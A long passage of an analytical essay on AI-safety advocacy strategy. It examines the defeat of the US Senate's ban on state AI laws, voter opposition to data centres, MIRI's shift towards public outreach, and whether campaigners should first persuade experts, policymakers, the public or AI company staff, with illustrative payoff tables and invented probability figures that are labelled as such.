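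The margin also overstates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Cruz, who had led the effort for the ban, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Fifty-two of the 53 Republican senators voted the same way, although about three in ten Republican voters supported the ban. A closer vote a day earlier would have better reflected what senators wanted.

Public opinion could still have mattered indirectly. Governors and campaigners can threaten a senator with angry voters more convincingly when polls show that most voters agree with them, even if few of those voters have heard of the issue yet. Republicans could also easily use the argument about children, which did well in the message tests. But opponents of the ban were also defending existing state laws, and blocking a change is generally easier than making one.

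The ban's supporters soon tried again. ScheerPost (2025) describes a new House bill in September, and that autumn Cruz and Steve Scalise, a House Republican leader, tried to revive the ban. According to Demand Progress, a campaign group, more than 250 organisations asked Congress to keep it out of a defence spending bill, and the campaign's supporters took more than 61,000 petition actions. That is about 114 for each member of Congress, enough to notice but not enough to worry many of them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. That party leaders tried again within months suggests public opposition alone did not decide the matter in July 2025.

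### Data centres as a comparison

Voters care more about data centres. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area and 48 percent were strongly opposed. Pew found that 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8 percent liked such leaders. Even Republican voters who had an opinion disliked these leaders by about three to one.

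Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that midterm candidates in both parties were taking up ideas such as a pause on data centres because voters had turned against the projects. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium. But Democrats who hoped to run for president avoided Sanders's proposal to pause AI itself. Two weeks later, Data for Progress found 68 percent support for his bill, about the same as the opposition to local data centres. Politicians' greater willingness to back a pause on data centres therefore suggests that the size of the majority is not all that counts.

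Salience probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. People who live near a data centre have to put up with its drawbacks whatever they think of AI. Local governments can also refuse permission for a data centre, but they can't stop a company from training a model. A presidential hopeful will need donors across the country and an answer on China, so proposing an AI pause is riskier for them than opposing a data centre in Michigan is for a Senate candidate.

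Laws changed more slowly than speeches. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that legislators in about a dozen states were considering bans on data centre construction, but that the bills making progress were generally modest. Mollenkamp, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, wrote that a federal moratorium proposed that month by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was unlikely to advance in a Republican Congress. By Giella's count, voters have approved nearly every measure restricting data centres, but these results don't show that legislators follow public opinion, because voters decided the measures directly.

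The federal moratorium would have lasted until Congress passed laws to regulate AI, so it used a salient issue to advance a less salient one. It is unclear whether voters would go along with this. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that hostility to data centres and fear of extinction are distinct kinds of opposition to AI. The AI Policy Institute found some connection between voters' views on data centres and on wider rules. In its polling, 57 percent of voters preferred a local ban to a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent preferred a ban to a data centre with safeguards. Those safeguards also covered transparency and protection for workers, so the drop doesn't show how many people were thinking about extreme risks. A town that refuses a data centre has usually got what it wanted, and the company can train the same model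 in another state.

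## Arguments about which audience to persuade first

Campaigners for more precautions on AI have limited money and staff, so they have to choose whom to persuade first. Nearly all think governments will have to act, but they disagree about who can get governments to do it. Some of the premises behind their answers have much better support than others.

### Experts first

One argument for persuading experts first builds on Haas's point that officials turn to specialists when a problem is too technical for them. When specialists disagree in public, an official who would rather wait can find one who sees no hurry. On this view, campaigners should build a consensus among experts to take that excuse away.

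Lisa Thiergart argued for something close to this inside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that Nate Soares leads as president. MIRI's account of its change of strategy includes her dissent. She wanted to persuade government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies with technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments. She expected more from building a research consensus than from hoping for major laws within one to three years.

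Officials seem to defer to experts, or at least to famous ones. Sunak justified his plans by pointing to the developers' warnings, and ControlAI's staff start their briefings with the list of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement. In both cases a few dozen well-known names were enough without a consensus, which suggests that campaigners don't need to persuade the rest of the field. MIRI came to this conclusion in its 2024 communications strategy. It didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and didn't think it had to. It hoped instead to reach some of the advisers policymakers trust, particularly those with national security backgrounds.

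It is less clear that disagreement among experts causes delay. Sunak said that some experts thought the worst would never happen, and he set up a testing institute anyway. Trump called the danger a hoax, and a consensus among researchers might not have changed his mind, since he said much the same about climate change.

A consensus may also be out of reach. Paid debates lasting weeks or months hardly changed the forecasts of people who already knew the subject. But the sceptics among them named experimental findings that would change their minds, which supports Thiergart's preference for experiments over philosophical argument. Experiments are also useful to people who want to persuade other audiences first. Ben Lake, one of the few British MPs to have spoken at length about superintelligence, relied heavily on tests by Apollo Research.

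### Policymakers first

Other people would go straight to legislators, officials and their advisers. They argue that persuading a small audience takes less time, keeps the issue out of party politics, allows more honest argument, and doesn't depend on voters caring about a remote danger.

Defenders of the quiet approach worry that voters might split into camps for and against AI safety. Advocates would then lose the cooperation of one party, and the other would neglect any concern that didn't suit its ideology. One objection is that AI will become partisan whatever safety advocates do, because it changes people's jobs. Defenders answer that limits on the most powerful models would barely affect most people's lives, and that American parties cooperate on many issues voters ignore, such as corn subsidies and copyright.

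In the United States, the argument for keeping quiet now looks weaker than the objection to it. State votes on AI were already unusually partisan by 2022, before any mass campaign about extinction. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that many Democrats ran against the AI industry in the 2026 midterms and won. The split isn't complete, though. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a pro-industry fund spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then came out for state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. The argument for keeping quiet may still hold in countries where AI hasn't yet become an election issue.

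It is less clear which audience advocates would be more honest with. Uncertainty is easier to explain to 20 officials than to 20 million voters, and public debate encourages slogans. But in private meetings, advocates are tempted to say less than they believe. MIRI complained that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private and gave "the watered-down version" in public.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign, made the same complaint in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. Experts had warned him that he could not raise extinction with politicians because it lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can discuss without losing respectability. He thinks they were wrong. In his view, a campaign has to get lawmakers' attention, inform them, persuade them and help them act, and persuasion is the easiest of the four because lawmakers already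 want to stay alive. He says most have never heard the argument.

One reader replied that attention and information might get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that costs companies a lot of money requires real conviction. Another looked up five randomly chosen MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement and found that only one, Lake, had any discoverable comments on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing on AI or comments about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres. Five is a tiny sample, but ControlAI could easily repeat the check for everyone on its list. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public actions, each harder than the last. The kill switch amendment would have been a good test of this if MPs had voted on it.

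The argument about remoteness is that voters mostly care about what affects their daily lives, and may ignore AI risk until it has done severe harm, which might be too late. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that pandemics and asteroids come in all sizes, so the world is likely to suffer a smaller one first, while a disaster with misaligned AI could be all or nothing. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this argument, since it gave the public a concrete warning without a catastrophe. Voters still ranked AI well below the economy that October.

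Legislators can be short-sighted too. Defenders of the quiet approach point to biological weapons and asteroids, which officials deal with although hardly any voters ask them to. They add that President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the controls on chip exports owed little to public opinion. Export controls are the best of these examples because, unlike tracking asteroids, they reduce rich companies' profits, but national security hawks also backed them.

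Policies won this way are also easy to reverse, which reduces the advantage of winning them quickly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists the insiders' main successes, including Biden's executive order, the British testing institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. By November 2025, Trump had rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

### The public first

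People who would persuade the public first think that politicians won't act against a powerful industry unless voters reward them for it, and that years of private persuasion have achieved too little. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes this case at length and quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who thinks the AI safety movement can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with organised groups of voters.

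The industry has the money, but some of it supports regulation. A fund called Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit, and spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Public First, which Dario Amodei and others finance, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour regulation. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the difference doesn't show which fund was more effective.

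Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, concluded that members of Congress now fear voters more than they fear the industry's spending. An exit poll reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* partly supports him: 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. But the question combined the two issues, and Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that AI came closest to being on the ballot in local votes about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. A member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters without addressing extinction risk.

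Public-first advocates also appeal to history. Noah Wilson argues that societies have dealt with the gravest threats only after public feeling forced institutions to respond. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that researchers have credited nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. That figure leaves out the groups that achieved nothing. A new campaign has good prospects if there were 600 serious campaigns in that period, but not if there were 30,000. Movements can also have effects their members never wanted, and some people blame the protests of 1968 for helping to elect Richard Nixon.

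How much the public matters depends partly on what campaigners want. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* argues that even the best policy that could pass under current political constraints would be hopelessly weak, so campaigners have to change the constraints. Someone who thinks only a worldwide pause is enough has reason to accept this, but campaigners who would be content with compulsory testing may be able to get it from the politicians now in office.

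The case for persuading the public first also depends on whether campaigners can change people's opinions. Wilson tested this by giving 100 Americans one of four readings on AI risk, each about three minutes long. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned. But he had no comparison group, and he asked people directly how the reading had affected them, which encourages the answer he was hoping for. The first 20 participants were also his friends and family. Field's small experiment on AI experts did have a comparison group and found no significant change, though experts may be harder to persuade than the public.

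Even if opinion changes, the wrong laws could follow. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while the most useful AI policies keep changing. For example, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by now be campaigning for an unusable policy. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still keep to their goal because they can see deaths fall, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, to take over the movement.

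McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups which organise will decide what the law contains. This is a good reason for safety advocates to join a coalition, but it doesn't explain how they would stop their partners from settling for an age limit on chatbots.

Leicht also fears that opponents will dismiss genuine public concern as astroturf, a fake popular movement funded by donors. He thinks the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws because the opposition to it was visibly authentic. That example is weaker than he suggests, since organised groups did more to defeat the ban than voters did. But he was right to expect the accusation, because when AI company researchers spoke out a year later, David Sacks called it a coordinated media operation.

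Extremists could damage the whole field's reputation too. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. PauseAI condemned the attack. But radicals sometimes help moderates. Researchers at Social Change Lab found that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress. Leicht replies that this works only when people can tell the moderates from the radicals, which is difficult when both have the same donors. He would rather support small groups with a narrow cause and their own members, such as the youth organisation Encode.

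### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has tried to persuade several of these audiences. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They abandoned that idea by about 2003. For most of the next two decades, MIRI concentrated on technical research and on people who might contribute to it.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its priorities. Its leaders had by then lost hope in the research programme they began in 2017, and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Officials and the public had also reacted to talk of extinction more sensibly than the leaders expected. That year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their p(doom).

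MIRI's main audience in 2024 was policymakers and their staff, so its strategy was not quite public-first. It wanted to reach voters because elected politicians like to please them. It decided against protests and grass-roots organising. It also refused to soften its message, because it thought governments would pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

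That asks a lot of policymakers, who often support policies for their own reasons. The senior Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong about extinction still wanted a select committee on AI. MIRI would reply that legislators who are only partly convinced pass measures that are too weak, and Congress's record so far is consistent with that.

One reader of the announcement objected that it was too early to give up on technical research, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. Another feared that if alignment research appeared to make progress in the next few years, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed for any other warning. A third answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

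The main product of the new strategy was Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and drew endorsements from people as different as Ben Bernanke and Steve Bannon. According to MIRI (2025), the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. Several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, but MIRI conceded that it "remains to be seen" how much of that influence will lead to action.

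Politicians are polite to authors, so what they do in public is better evidence of persuasion than what they tell authors. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in a congressional hearing and recommended it. But he had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007, so the book probably didn't change his mind, though it gave him something to cite. Bernie Sanders is a more promising example of persuasion. Transformer reports that he met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and he proposed a ban on superintelligence that September. But he had already appeared with Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025, so he may have taken the meeting because he was already interested.

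By mid-2026 MIRI had shifted further towards persuading the public. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, hoping that people who come for those subjects will keep reading about extinction risk. MIRI now also asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington, which it had no plans to do in 2024. The march will take place only if 100,000 people sign up, so nobody has to take the risk of being first, which was a problem for ControlAI's first signatories.

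MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. No one knows what effect this spending had. When MIRI announced in the autumn that the global conversation on AI had begun, it mentioned developments that all started inside the AI companies: Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from company staff and executives, and a series of incidents with AI systems.

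### AI company staff first

A few hundred people decide what the leading AI companies train and when they release it. Campaigners wouldn't need Congress if they could persuade these people. Critics usually reply that these people already know the arguments and that commercial competition stops them from acting.

There is good evidence for the reply. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee told colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some staff were urging executives to pause. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public, had Chinese rivals, and feared that agreeing with each other to slow down might break antitrust law. In their July letter, company employees also blamed competition, and Amodei was among those who signed it, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on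 US govt*. If the head of a company feels unable to slow down alone, convincing a few more of his engineers won't change that.

Persuasion can still change what an executive would do if competitors slowed down as well. In this example, higher invented scores mean outcomes the executive likes better:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Unworried executive slows | 3 | 0 |
| Unworried executive races | 4 | 1 |
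| Worried executive slows | 3 | −6 |
| Worried executive races | −2 | −5 |

The unworried executive does better by racing whatever the rival does. The worried one thinks a race by anyone is dangerous, and so prefers to slow down if the rival does. If the rival races, the danger is there anyway, so the worried executive races too, to avoid losing the market as well. Persuading both executives therefore doesn't end the race, but it makes possible an agreement that neither would otherwise have kept. Altman's position in September was much like the worried executive's, as he told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

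Gold quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Employees can also win smaller concessions on their own. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the company president's support for Leading the Future that he withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Withdrawing it did not put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its competitors, which may be why the protest worked.

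Not everyone in the industry knows and accepts the arguments. The few industry staff in Field's survey, for example, tended to think the risks were overstated. Persuasion also doesn't always make people more careful, as Coxon's account of why his colleagues at Anthropic kept racing suggests. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of the danger, but it also helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

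### Comparing audiences by scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare causes on three measures. Scale is how much it would matter to succeed, neglectedness is how little other people are already doing, and tractability is how much difference extra effort would make. In 2026 one advocate of public outreach used the same measures to compare audiences:

| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
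|---|---|---|---|
| Public | High, but works through policymakers | High | Uncertain |
| Policymakers | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, given access |
| AI company staff | Very high per person | Low | Low, because of incentives |

The tentative conclusion was that campaigners underrate the public. The advocate admitted that all the ratings were judgements, but some are better supported than others. The low tractability rating for company staff fits what staff have said about competition. The uncertainty about the public reflects a dispute between political scientists. The rating for policymakers depends on whether campaigners can get meetings with them, and ControlAI's success with cold emails suggests that this is easier than many people assume.

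The neglectedness ratings have the least support. The advocate noted that investment in AI reached about $250 billion in 2024 and that spending on safety was well under 0.1% of that. This shows that safety as a whole is short of money, but not how the money is divided between audiences, which apparently nobody has added up. An audience can also be neglected because people tried to persuade it and gave up.

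The scale column also mixes units. One company researcher matters far more than one voter, but there are many millions of voters, so comparing "high" with "very high per person" requires multiplying influence per person by the number of people in the group. The table also leaves out experts who work outside the companies.

Which audience to persuade first depends mainly on how likely a change in public opinion is to change policy, which nobody knows. Suppose a campaigner has $1 million, and take the following invented figures. Spending it on briefings for policymakers has a 4 percent chance of getting a useful law passed. Spending it on the public has a 30 percent chance of shifting opinion noticeably, and *q* is the chance that such a shift then produces the law. Spending it on company staff has a 50 percent chance of convincing them. If they are convinced, there is a 2 percent chance that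 they slow down without a law, which would be about as useful as the law.

| *q* | Public | Policymakers | Company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% | 4% | 1% |

The public ranks above policymakers when *q* is above 4 ÷ 30, or about 13 percent. At 2 percent, the public comes last. Existing research doesn't establish whether *q* is above or below that threshold. Gilens and Page's results suggest that *q* is close to zero when the public has neither the affluent nor interest groups on its side. Burstein's review is more encouraging, but his figure is a share of cases and can't be used as *q*. Neither measured what happens when a campaign moves opinion by a few points.

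### How the audiences affect each other

The audiences influence each other, but the calculation treats them as separate. A legislator may not act on a briefing until voters ask about AI. Suppose a shift in public opinion raises the success rate of briefings from 4 to 15 percent. A campaigner who spent $2 million on both briefings and a public campaign would then have a 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.3 percent chance of getting the law. If the two efforts worked independently, with *q* at 5 percent, the combined chance would be only about 5.5 percent.

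The effect could also be negative. If Leicht is right that a popular campaign makes one party hostile, the success rate might fall to 2 percent whenever opinion shifts. The combined chance would then be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 percent, which is less than the briefings would achieve alone for half the money. People who want to do everything at once are therefore also making an assumption, that the campaign won't make the briefings less likely to succeed.

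Some campaigners have successfully addressed more than one audience at the same time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, told Transformer that he looks to the movement against the slave trade, which worked on both Parliament and the public. Its committee formed in 1787 and Parliament banned the trade in 1807, which would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years. The AI Policy Institute also works with both audiences, on a small scale, by polling voters and briefing members of Congress.

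After reading *Messages, Frames and Messengers*, which recommends learning from climate campaigns, one commenter suggested finding out whether a lack of public engagement is what holds AI safety back, and for which audience. A fair test would give each audience the same budget and message, and would count actions that take commitment, such as sponsoring a bill. It would also randomly assign legislators to four groups. One would get briefings, another would have advertisements run in their districts, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. Comparing the groups would show whether public pressure makes the briefings more or less effective.

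The US House is rather small for a randomised test of briefings. If 10 percent of unbriefed members sponsored a bill, briefing half the House would have to raise the rate among briefed members to about 19 percent for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The more than 7,000 state legislators would be a better choice, and researchers have already run randomised trials with them. National news would still reach all four groups, so the test would measure only what local advertising adds.

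Researchers could choose engineers at random and give them something to read. No one could run the same test on the companies, which decide whether to slow down, because only a handful build the most advanced models.
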